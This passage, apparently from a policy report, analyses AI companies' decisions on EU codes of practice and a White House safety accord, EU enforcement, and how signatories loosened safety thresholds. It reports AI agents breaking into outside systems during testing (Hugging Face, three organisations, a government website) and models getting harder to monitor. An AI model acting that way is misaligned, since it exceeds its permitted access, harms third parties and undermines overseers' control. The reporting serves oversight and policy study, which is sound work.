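Markus Reinisch, Meta's vice-president for public policy in Europe, announced the decision in a short statement, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*. He argued that people need tools to identify AI-generated media as it becomes more photorealistic. He pointed out that Meta had been working on this since February 2024, when it announced how it would label such content on its platforms. It had also released a research demo of a tool that detects images made with Meta AI and was working on common methods with other companies.

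Reinisch then warned that a growing array of labels could end up "overwhelming people" and make regulation more complex for providers. Google had made a similar complaint when it signed four days earlier, PPC Land reported. Reinisch did not mention lighter supervision, legal certainty or the Code that Meta had refused to sign.

Meta probably confirmed its decision on Monday 27 July, the last day for companies to send in their forms if they wanted to be on the first public list. The statement appeared on Tuesday 28 July, and Reinisch wrote that Meta had confirmed its decision earlier that week. Meta may have wanted to appear on that list beside its competitors, or it may simply have used all the time it had.

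### What had changed since 2025

The content-labelling code covers a much narrower subject than the Code. It doesn't regulate how Meta collects training data, which copyright policy it adopts or how it tests its most capable models. Kaplan complained that the 2025 text went far beyond the Act. That complaint would be harder to make about the labelling code, because Article 50 of the Act itself requires providers to mark their output.

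Meta's existing labels reduced the work that signing required but did not eliminate it. A free detection service for everything that Meta's systems generate takes much more work than a research demo for images, and watermarking ordinary chatbot text is a different task from labelling pictures on Instagram.

Meta also had a commercial reason to sign. More than 8 million advertisers were using at least one of its AI tools for making ads by the end of March 2026, according to PPC Land. An advertiser that publishes a deepfake must disclose it, and reliable marks from Meta would give the advertiser a record of how the image was made. Signing could therefore reassure advertisers, who provide most of Meta's income.

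The timing also differed. When Meta refused the Code, more than a year remained before the Commission could fine it. It signed the content-labelling code five days before Article 50 took effect, with the same maximum fines as the rules on general-purpose models. The December extension made the deadline less urgent for Meta's existing systems, but any new system had to comply from August. Lower expected fines, F in the participation condition, were therefore a benefit of signing almost immediately.

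Meta was also in more trouble with the European Commission. On 10 July 2026, less than three weeks before Meta signed, the Commission reached a preliminary finding that the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram broke the Digital Services Act. Meta may have wanted to look cooperative, but there is no direct evidence that this affected its decision.

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the second pledge, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", on 29 September 2026. It is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

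The text takes up about a page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that each company should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that the model does not hack other systems.
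2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

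Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In principle, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could treat a broken public promise as deception, but Trump did not name it among the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

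On 3 December the companies and the chairs of Trump's AI task force added deadlines for four of the accord's goals, though the accord remained non-binding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies have until 31 December to hire their external auditors, and the deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). It is too early to tell whether Meta will keep its promises.

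#### Why the companies signed without any relief

In the months before the accord, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed tests in which their models reached systems outside the test environment. A week before the meeting, OpenAI revealed that one of its agents had hacked an Australian government website, according to Euronews' *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026). Lawmakers and the public were calling for regulation, but Congress was deadlocked and Trump opposed new federal legislation.

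*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the accord as Washington's decision to answer these failures with self-regulation. Zuckerberg and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord a start. According to Duball, Alex Pascal, who directs a Harvard centre on internet and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the risks.

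The accord offered no relief from inspections or fines, since no federal regulator was threatening to impose them. The companies may have hoped that visible self-regulation would make new laws less likely. But that would benefit every developer, including those that hadn't signed, so it gave each company only a weak reason to join. Trump had brought the industry's leaders together, however, and an executive who refused to sign would have stood out. Pleasing the president probably mattered more to Meta than the accord's text, because the company had counted on his administration's support in its disputes with Europe.

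#### External auditors in Washington and Brussels

The third layer resembles the safety chapter's disputed measure on independent external evaluators. Meta rejected that chapter in 2025 but later accepted an outside auditor in Washington, under a text that lacks the Code's exceptions. A dislike of outside scrutiny therefore cannot fully explain why Meta refused to sign the Code.

The obligations are still very different in practice. Under the accord, auditors check whether a company's controls work as intended and report to a committee of the company's own board. A signatory to the safety chapter reports to a regulator, which can use what it learns to start proceedings. Signing the chapter can therefore be much riskier for a company than signing the accord, even where the wording is similar.

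### Comparing the three pledges

| | The Code | Content-labelling code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's decision | July 2025 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
| Cost of the content to Meta | Probably high | Probably moderate | Unclear until the companies agree on standards |
| Relief offered | Supervision focused on the Code, less paperwork | Nearly the same, and valid with every EU authority | None |
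| Enforcement | Legal duties, but no fines for another year | Legal duties, with fines possible within days for new systems | None |
| Meta's choice | Refused | Signed the providers' section | Signed |
| xAI's choice | Signed the safety chapter | Not on the list | Signed |

Meta refused one EU code and signed another, although the Commission offered nearly the same relief for both, so the offer alone was not enough to persuade it. Meta also signed the accord without any relief, so it does not need relief to join a pledge. The content and timing of each pledge, and the politics around it, must also matter.

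It is harder to tell which of these made the difference for the content-labelling code, because its requirements became cheaper for Meta to meet in the same year that fines came closer. Two sets of invented figures, in millions of euros a year, illustrate the problem. Both assume that signing saves Meta 5 in paperwork and, once fines are possible, 10 in expected fines. Both leave out reputation, and they differ only in the cost of the extra measures.

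| | If content decided | If timing decided |
|---|---|---|
| The Code in July 2025 | 5 + 0 − 30 = −25 | 5 + 0 − 12 = −7 |
| Content-labelling code in July 2026 | 5 + 10 − 3 = +12 | 5 + 10 − 10 = +5 |
| Content-labelling code, if fines were a year away | 5 + 0 − 3 = +2 | 5 + 0 − 10 = −5 |
| The Code after August 2026 | 5 + 10 − 30 = −15 | 5 + 10 − 12 = +3 |

Both columns match what Meta did in July 2025 and July 2026. They differ in the third and last rows, but only the last row describes a situation that occurred. If timing had been decisive, Meta should have signed the Code once the Commission could impose fines. It had not signed as of late October 2026, so the content is the more likely explanation.

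This evidence is not conclusive, because Meta would stay out in the last column too if it valued avoiding the embarrassment of reversing its refusal at more than €3 million a year. Relief may still have mattered, since in both columns Meta would have refused the content-labelling code if the Commission had offered none, unless it gained enough in reputation or from its advertisers.

xAI's choices fit the timing explanation even less well. It signed the safety chapter when any fine was a year away, and it stayed out of the content-labelling code when fines were about to become possible. The subject of each pledge is a better guide to its decisions, since xAI accepted both pledges on safety and declined the chapters on transparency and copyright as well as the content-labelling code.

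## Enforcement since August 2026 and the treatment of signatories

OpenAI and Anthropic, the first companies that the Commission may formally investigate under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, both signed the whole Code. Investigating them wouldn't break the Commission's promise to signatories, which was simpler supervision rather than exemption from investigation. But in the Commission's first four months with enforcement powers, there has been no clear public case of a signatory getting easier treatment than a non-signatory.

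### The powers, from a question to a fine

The Commission gained four main powers over model providers on 2 August 2026, as 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, explains. In rising order of severity, it can:

1. Request documents and information (Article 91). If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company then risks a fine for failing to respond, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.
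2. Evaluate a model (Article 92), using its own staff or independent experts.
3. Request corrective measures (Article 93). It can invite the company to a structured dialogue and make any commitments the company offers legally binding.
4. Impose a fine (Article 101). It must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, which can't exceed 50 pages.

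The Commission can use the first three powers without waiting for formal proceedings. Under its procedural rules of July 2026, it can also reopen a closed case if the company breaks a binding commitment or supplied misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. When it appoints outside evaluators, it must consider whether they have had a contract with any provider in the previous 12 months. This could count against some of the best-qualified testers, because AI developers hire them too.

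These rules don't mention the Code, so signatories go through the same procedure as non-signatories. Any lighter treatment has to come from how often the Commission uses its powers, and against whom.

A second set of procedural rules was still a draft in October, and the Commission planned to adopt it by the end of 2026. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it covers AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model or that form part of a very large online platform. Signing the Code won't help a company much with such systems, because the Code covers only the duties for models.

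### The requests of 24 August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that supervision before August had been very cooperative and that the requests, though titled "Simple request for information", were not so simple. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55.

In Mätzler's reading, the AI Office now expects a provider either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. That is stricter than the Act, which requires companies outside the Code to meet Articles 53 and 55 rather than the Code's chapters. Mätzler's wording may be imprecise. If the AI Office does take this view, a company gains less by staying out, because it still has to match most of the Code's measures.

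Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described the requests to Euractiv two days later. Some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about:

- how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor AI systems can steal a model;
- how much access they give external evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

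Separately, the AI Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules.

Virkkunen said that some providers had not received the safety questions because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with them in recent months. This fits the promise to signatories, who were told to expect fewer requests and have a regular channel to the AI Office. If the AI Office skipped companies because it already knew what they were doing, signatories were probably among them.

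But Virkkunen didn't say that signing was the reason, and she didn't name the recipients. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. In October, Virkkunen told the AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of outside experts, that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Most of the leading Western developers have signed the Code, so if the AI Office had spared them all, the recipients would be mainly Meta, xAI and Chinese companies. Her description fits a mixture of signatories and other companies just as well.

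Even a full list of the companies that received formal requests might not show whether signing the Code helps a company avoid them. A company that has a good relationship with regulators is more likely both to sign and to answer informal questions, so it might have avoided a formal request without signing. The evidence would be better if a company had cooperated fully without signing and still received a request that similar signatories did not.

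### Agents that escaped from testing

The Commission sent its next requests to two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic later said that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin reports, citing Euronews. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) named both companies as recipients.

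The questions cover how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessment and security. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asks about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, a spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. No fine against a model provider had become public by 6 December.

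Google and Meta had the same problem as OpenAI and Anthropic. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes Google's statement in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Meta, which hasn't signed the Code, had also disclosed a test in which its model reached outside systems.

| Company | Signed the Code | Incident during testing | Publicly known EU action by 6 December 2026 |
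|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In full | Models broke into Hugging Face | Formal requests; proceedings reportedly in preparation |
| Anthropic | In full | Claude gained access to three organisations | Formal requests; proceedings reportedly in preparation |
| Google | In full | Gemini entered three companies' systems | None specific to the incident |
| Meta | No | A model reached systems outside the test environment | None specific to the incident |

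Meta did not sign the code, yet as far as is publicly known, it is not the company under the most pressure from the AI Office. OpenAI and Anthropic signed and volunteered documents, but still received formal requests once the AI Office found their answers inadequate. This suggests that a serious incident matters more than a signature in deciding whom the Commission investigates first. The comparison is rough, because the incidents differed in severity, Google disclosed its own later, and the Commission may have sent requests that nobody has reported.

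The cases may also fail because the Act exempts research activities. Both incidents happened during testing, so lawyers doubt that the Act applies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission's guidelines support this view because they count the main training run as part of a model's life, but they don't bind the Court of Justice. If the Court decided that the Act doesn't cover these tests, the Commission couldn't fine either company for them, even if the company had broken its commitments as a signatory.

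Signing the code could still reduce a fine for OpenAI or Anthropic, but outsiders would learn by how much only if the Commission explained the reduction in its decision.

### Who publishes training-data summaries

By late August 2026, many providers had published only cursory summaries of their training data or none at all, according to Euractiv. Some of the companies without a summary may have only older models, for which summaries aren't due until August 2027. Virkkunen said that the Commission had contacted developers that hadn't published a summary or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright. She did not mention the Code when describing these requests.

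No published study appears to have compared signatories' summaries with those of other companies, and little can be inferred from the number of requests. The Commission publicly lists 21 companies that signed the copyright chapter. More than 30 companies received requests, so at least ten of them were not on that list. Anywhere from none to all 21 of the listed companies could have received one.

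The limited evidence suggests that signing the Code poorly predicts how open a company is about its training data. The German benchmark MÖVE found signatories no more open than non-signatories, and xAI published two training-data summaries without signing the copyright chapter. There is no strong reason to expect a difference, because the Code adds nothing to the duty to publish these summaries. A company might sign to get help with the vaguer duties and still reveal as little as possible about its data.

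Researchers could test this without the Commission's help. The official template includes a question on whether the provider has signed the Code's commitments on copyright opt-outs, so they could use the published summaries to compare signatories with non-signatories. They would also need a list of the providers that had published nothing, because leaving out these worst performers would make whichever group had more of them look better than it was.

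### Why relief needs a credible threat

A promise of lighter supervision gives companies a reason to sign the Code only if they expect heavier supervision outside it. The reduction in expected fines from signing (F) cannot exceed the fines a company would expect as a non-signatory, so if it would expect none, F is zero at best.

In the worked example, a large company that hadn't signed the Code was assumed to have a 2 percent chance of being fined each year, which made its expected fine €18 million. If that chance were only 0.5 percent, the expected fine would be €4.5 million, and signing could save the company at most that amount, even if signatories were never fined. If a signatory's chance of being fined stayed at 1 percent, signing would increase its expected fines by €2.25 million. This could happen if signatories' detailed reports drew the AI Office's attention while it ignored other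 companies.

How much administrative work a company saves by signing also depends on scrutiny. A company that expects no questions from regulators can skip the gap analysis and keep thin records, so not signing takes less work.

#### How many people enforce the rules

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026. Its regulation and compliance team had 34 people and its AI safety team had 38. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigned for stricter enforcement, said only about 35 people work on enforcement. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

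The AI Office also gets outside help from the European Commission's Scientific Panel, which can alert it to systemic risks. Most of the panel's 60 members are academics. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss models escaping control. Its members include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped write the Code's safety chapter, so the AI Office can consult people who know what signatories promised. The Commission can also appoint panel members directly as evaluators.

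The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on someone else's model and suspect its provider of breaking the rules, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Such tips could matter most when they concern companies that have not signed the Code, because the AI Office expects to know less about them.

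A small office can still make a credible threat if it concentrates on a few companies, as Touzet recommended. Suppose that ten developers have models with systemic risk, seven of them have signed the Code, and the AI Office has 35 investigators in five teams of seven. All of these figures except the 35 are invented. The table shows each company's chance of being investigated under three ways of using the teams.

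| Use of the five teams | Company outside the Code | Average signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all ten companies | 50% | 50% |
| Companies outside the Code first, then signatories | 100% | 29% |
| Four teams on serious incidents at two signatories, one on a company outside | 33% | 29% |

In the second row, signing reduces the chance of an investigation by 71 percentage points. In the third, it makes a difference of less than 5 percentage points because the AI Office has run out of staff, even though its policy towards signatories hasn't changed. The third row is closer to the situation in late 2026, when the best-known cases involved two signatories.

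If all 38 extra posts went to enforcement, the AI Office could form ten teams, enough to investigate both incidents and every company outside the Code. A larger budget for the regulator would therefore make signing more attractive without any new promise to signatories.

### Dialogue or early penalties

Before enforcement began, researchers and civil society groups wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and to Virkkunen, asking them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the rules would be credible only if the Commission imposed penalties where appropriate. Touzet, whose organisation helped coordinate the letter, thought the first three to six months would influence enforcement for years. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

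Dialogue has advantages for an office of this size. It can get information from companies faster than a legal dispute would, and a signatory that is fined for admitting a problem may be less open about the next one. But the AI Office talked to providers for a year, and many still published poor training-data summaries or none. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, and urged the AI Office to be more active.

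Pressure from the United States makes it riskier for the Commission to impose penalties. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Most leading AI developers are American. If they conclude that the Commission will avoid fining any of them, the promise of smaller fines will no longer be an advantage of signing the code, and Meta will have one less reason to reconsider its refusal to sign.

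Opening proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would show companies outside the Code that the threat of enforcement is real, which raises F, but it might also convince them that signing offers little protection when something goes wrong. Which effect has more influence on the incentive to sign probably depends on how the Commission next treats companies that haven't signed. If it investigated a comparable incident at one of them more harshly, the first effect would probably be stronger.

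In November a second group of campaigners and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market. Uuk reports that the group also wanted the EU to check providers' claims independently, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

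Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, makes a related criticism of supervision based on the Code. The Code specifies which stages of development providers should report on but often leaves them to decide what is relevant. For instance, when OpenAI tested the capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model, it counted refusals as successes, assuming that the model could do the tasks it refused. Martino Lena considers this defensible but points out that it is a judgment about which mistake is worse, and that OpenAI was not obliged to present it as one. An AI Office that only checks whether a signatory has followed the listed measures could miss such choices, which would make signing more comfortable for companies but weaken supervision.

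## Whether a signature prevents a company from weakening its safety rules

A company that signs the safety chapter can still relax its own safety rules, but it has to give the AI Office its reasons in writing. How much this restrains the company depends partly on how easily it can leave the Code.

### What the safety chapter requires

The measures that matter most here, numbered as in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, are these:

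| Measure | The signatory's commitment |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | Write a Safety and Security Framework that sets out risk tiers and the safeguards each tier calls for |
| 1.2 | Carry out the Framework, with a full risk assessment before releasing a model |
| 1.3 | Keep the Framework up to date and record how and why it changes |
| 1.4 | Give the AI Office every version, unredacted, within five business days of approving it |
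| 4.1 | Explain why the tiers keep risk acceptable, and allow a safety margin |
| 4.2 | Proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable |
| 7.2 and 7.3 | Write a Model Report that justifies the release and gives all relevant test results |
| 7.6 | Update the report if the justification weakens, and usually every six months for the most capable models |
| 7.7 | Give the AI Office the report by the time of release |

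A risk tier is a level of danger, defined mainly by what a model can do. Each company sets its own tiers, but for the Code's four main risk areas the tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the one the model has reached.

Measure 1.3 lets a company change its Framework at any time. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore went too far in arguing that setting these criteria in advance stops companies from adjusting their risk tolerance just before a release.

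### Raising a risk threshold after signing

Suppose a company's Framework requires stronger safeguards once a model can complete 50 percent of a set of hacking tasks. Its new model completes 60 percent. The company would like to raise the threshold to 70 percent and release the model without the extra safeguards. All three figures are invented. Under the chapter, the company would have to:

1. Justify the new threshold (Measure 4.1). It must explain why a model scoring just under 70 percent is still acceptably safe, with a margin for errors such as tests that underestimate the model.
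2. Record the change (Measure 1.3). The changelog must say how and why the Framework changed, with a version number and date.
3. Send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it (Measure 1.4).
4. Report on the model (Measures 7.2, 7.3 and 7.7). The report must include the 60 percent score, how the company ran the test and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from it. It must also state the conditions under which the case for release would no longer hold.

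The company doesn't need the AI Office's permission for any of this. Measure 1.1 requires it to have an approved Framework at least two weeks before release, which should discourage last-minute changes, although the text sets no explicit deadline for updates. The company can submit the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith and it has provided an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. So the AI Office may see the detailed test results only after the public has started using the model.

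Outsiders see much less, because Measure 10.2 requires a company to publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The company may also remove sensitive material from them. CSET thought this significantly limited public scrutiny. A reader of the summary might learn that the threshold is 70 percent but not that it was 50 percent when the company tested the model.

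The AI Office would know both figures. It could ask for the records of key decisions that Measure 10.1 requires the company to keep, and then use its ordinary powers to evaluate the model or request a correction. To impose a fine, the Commission would have to show that the company had breached the Act, for instance by failing to mitigate a systemic risk under Article 55. If the changelog's only justification for the change was a competitor's launch date, that would help the Commission show a breach.

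The company might also have a good reason to raise the threshold. Later research may have found that the tasks were too easy, and that models scoring 60 percent still can't break into well-defended systems. The chapter has to allow for that, since a rule against ever raising a threshold would make companies reluctant to set cautious ones.

Ignoring the old threshold would be riskier for the company than changing it, because at least once a year the company must assess whether it has followed its own Framework and list any lapses and the reasons for them.

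### Changes that signatories have made

Anthropic has changed its safety policy often since signing the Code. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five new versions between February and July 2026, compared with four in the two years before the company signed. Three of the five revised a danger threshold.

An April version of Anthropic's safety rules clarified, and partly changed, the threshold for AI that automates AI research. The May version changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). The July version narrowed the automated-research threshold. Anthropic would not count it as crossed if AI tools were speeding up research dramatically but overall progress was steady or slowing.

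The February rewrite mattered more. Anthropic had previously committed to reducing the risks of its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, read this as the end of its promise not to release potentially unsafe models even if someone else did so first.

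Signing the Code didn't stop Anthropic from changing its published safety policy. But that policy isn't necessarily the Framework it must give the AI Office, because Anthropic says it uses separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond the policy or differ from it. It published one of these, the Anthropic Frontier Compliance Framework, for California's frontier AI law.

OpenAI also has two sets of rules. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the public summary of its Framework under the Code. OpenAI (2026) explained that the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and covers practices that go beyond the law. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the older document after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Under the Code, a serious incident of that kind can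 also require a company to reassess its Framework before the yearly deadline.

Splitting the rules in this way limits what a signature protects. A company can put what the Code requires in one document and its more ambitious promises in another, which it can then weaken about as easily as before it signed. The main obstacle is that the Code requires the first document to be "state-of-the-art", which its glossary defines as going beyond the practices that developers generally accept. If an ambitious promise has become part of the state of the art, dropping it could breach the company's commitments under the Code, whichever document contains it.

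### Leaving the Code

A signatory may withdraw at any time, and the European Commission mentions no notice period or penalty in its FAQ. When the Code changes, the Commission will invite signatories to sign the new text. A company that signed in 2025 could therefore avoid any stricter rules added later by not signing again, which is quieter than withdrawing. The FAQ doesn't address whether the company could go on relying on the old version.

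Neither route ends the company's duties under the Act. The company would lose the lighter supervision, and the Commission would treat it like any other company outside the Code, except that the AI Office would still have its old Framework and Model Reports. The office could ask why the company no longer did what it had once described as necessary, whereas a company that never signed would have no such record to explain.

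For a large developer these losses could still be small beside the value of an early release. In the earlier worked example, regulatory relief was worth €16.25 million a year to the large company, while the Code's extra measures cost it €30 million. Suppose that a looser threshold would let it release a model a month sooner and earn an extra €100 million, and that the AI Office read the Code as forbidding the change. By leaving, the company would gain, in the first year,

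100 + 30 − 16.25 = €113.75 million.

A company that wanted a looser safety threshold would remain a signatory only if the harm to its reputation from leaving the Code outweighed the gains. This assumes that the AI Act itself allows the looser threshold. If it doesn't, the company would face the same legal problem outside the Code.

This also limits how strictly the AI Office can interpret the Code where the Act is more lenient. Signatories will leave if an interpretation burdens them more than leaving would. More generous relief would give them more to lose by leaving, so the AI Office could require more of them.

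### Clauses about competitors

The AI Office had to consider such an interpretation in 2026, when it discussed what a signatory may do if a competitor releases a dangerous model. The discussion took place in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office set up on 2 February and which covered 29 signatories at the time, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), an EU compliance newsletter.

At its fourth meeting, on 17 July, the Taskforce discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a company may consider deploying unsafe models if its competitors do. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports the AI Office's position that companies could invoke such clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with appropriate safeguards on evidence and procedure. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) gives a similar account.

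Several signatories had clauses of this kind when they signed or soon afterwards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found such clauses, stated or implied, in six companies' frameworks. All of these companies except Meta had signed the whole Code.

| Signatory | Position in its 2025 framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
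| OpenAI | Could lower its safeguards if it confirmed the competitor's lapse, announced the change, did not meaningfully increase overall risk and stayed more protective than the competitor |
| Google | Might lower security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Microsoft | Considers how much a model adds to tools already available, including open models |
| Amazon | Considers how much a model adds to public research and existing tools |

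The argument for these clauses is that one company's caution achieves little if a terrorist can get the same help from another company's model. Anthropic adds that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful will set the pace of development, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research on the best models.

Williams and colleagues replied that a company can rarely be sure how capable a competitor's model is or how well it is protected. Some risks also grow with each unsafe model. If one model has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, they note, a second could double that chance. Even if every company considered a 5 percent increase in total risk negligible, ten successive increases of that size would raise it by 63 percent.

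According to Williams and colleagues, it was unclear in 2025 whether the Code allowed clauses that let a company relax its safety measures in response to a competitor's behaviour. One of them, Markus Anderljung, had been a vice-chair of the drafting. Under Commitment 6, which covers security, a company need not protect a model from theft if a more capable one is already free to download. The Code has no such exception for safety, and Measure 4.2 makes release depend on the risks "stemming from the model", which suggests that a company cannot justify weaker safety measures by what competitors do.

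In July, the AI Office therefore warned companies but also accepted that they could sometimes use such a clause. The accounts of the meeting don't define "exceptional". OpenAI's 2025 clause would come closest to meeting the AI Office's conditions, since it requires the company to confirm the facts rigorously and announce the change. OpenAI's 2026 document for regulators has a stricter rule on releases. The company says it won't deploy a model with unacceptable risk unless further safeguards reduce that risk, and the rule makes no exception for competitors' actions.

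Anthropic's 2026 policy fits less well, because it now routinely takes competitors' behaviour into account. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it promises to delay developing or releasing its most capable future models until it can make a strong case that they are safe. If every competitor at that level can make such a case, it promises to match them or wait. Otherwise, it would "strongly consider" a pause but does not promise one. Anthropic wrote in July that careless competitors had not yet forced it to make that choice. If the same conditions appeared in its Framework under the Code, the AI Office would have good reason to object.

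GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* partly defends the rewrite, arguing that a company should be honest about its constraints rather than retain commitments it won't follow. It also raises the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The Code offers some protection against that, since a signatory would have to defend any similar change to the AI Office.

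### Existing practice or enforceable practice

A sceptic could say that the relief achieved very little, because the leading developers already had safety frameworks. At least 12 companies had published or announced one by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the Code's Framework as similar to those company frameworks. METR (2025), an independent evaluator of AI models, wrote a sample framework based mainly on the Code and, to a lesser extent, on what company policies had in common.

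Companies' existing safety frameworks resemble the Code's safety chapter mostly in outline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that frameworks differed in how they defined risk tiers, how often companies tested and how much margin they left below a threshold. CSET argued in July 2025 that almost no companies had defined acceptable levels of risk and that the chapter went far beyond current practice. The Code requires every signatory to fill these gaps, though it lets each company decide much of the content.

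OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is the clearest sign that signing the Code has an effect. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's revised policy of April 2025 made mandatory testing for disinformation risks voluntary. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that every signatory to the safety chapter must assess, and OpenAI's 2026 document includes it. But the effect is incomplete, because OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and its public summary sets out no tiers for this risk, although Measure 4.1 requires measurable tiers.

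The Code makes existing practice only partly enforceable. The Commission can fine only breaches of the Act, but the Code does give officials a specific promise to point to. *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (Landauro, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a Commission spokesperson cited Anthropic's commitment to the Code when discussing cybersecurity models that weren't yet available in the EU. He said the commitment obliged the company to assess and mitigate risks, even from a service that might never be offered in Europe.

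Signing has not prevented companies from weakening their safety rules, but the evidence so far suggests that it makes doing so somewhat harder, mainly because the company has to explain itself to a regulator. xAI dropped both of its numerical limits in June 2026 while a signatory, and Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitment in February. Both did so before the Commission could fine anyone, when an unconvincing explanation carried little risk. The next signatory to loosen a threshold will have to defend its reasons to an office that can order it to correct the problem.

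## US environmental programmes that offered lighter inspection

The Code gives only a handful of decisions to study, and nobody can observe what the same companies would have done without the offer of lighter regulation. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has run voluntary programmes for thousands of polluters since 1991, and economists have compared the companies that joined with those that did not. Three of these programmes provide evidence on whether companies join to get lighter inspection.

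### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 EPA asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury. The targets were cuts of a third by 1992 and half by 1995, from 1988 levels. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, report that EPA invited 10,167 firms and 1,294 accepted. That 13 percent produced 59 percent of the releases in 1990. Their pledges were unenforceable. By EPA's count, the country reached the 50 percent target in 1994, a year early. The programme closed after about five years.

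EPA officially called participation "enforcement neutral", meaning that it would neither treat members more leniently nor scrutinise non-members more closely. It offered members publicity and some technical help.

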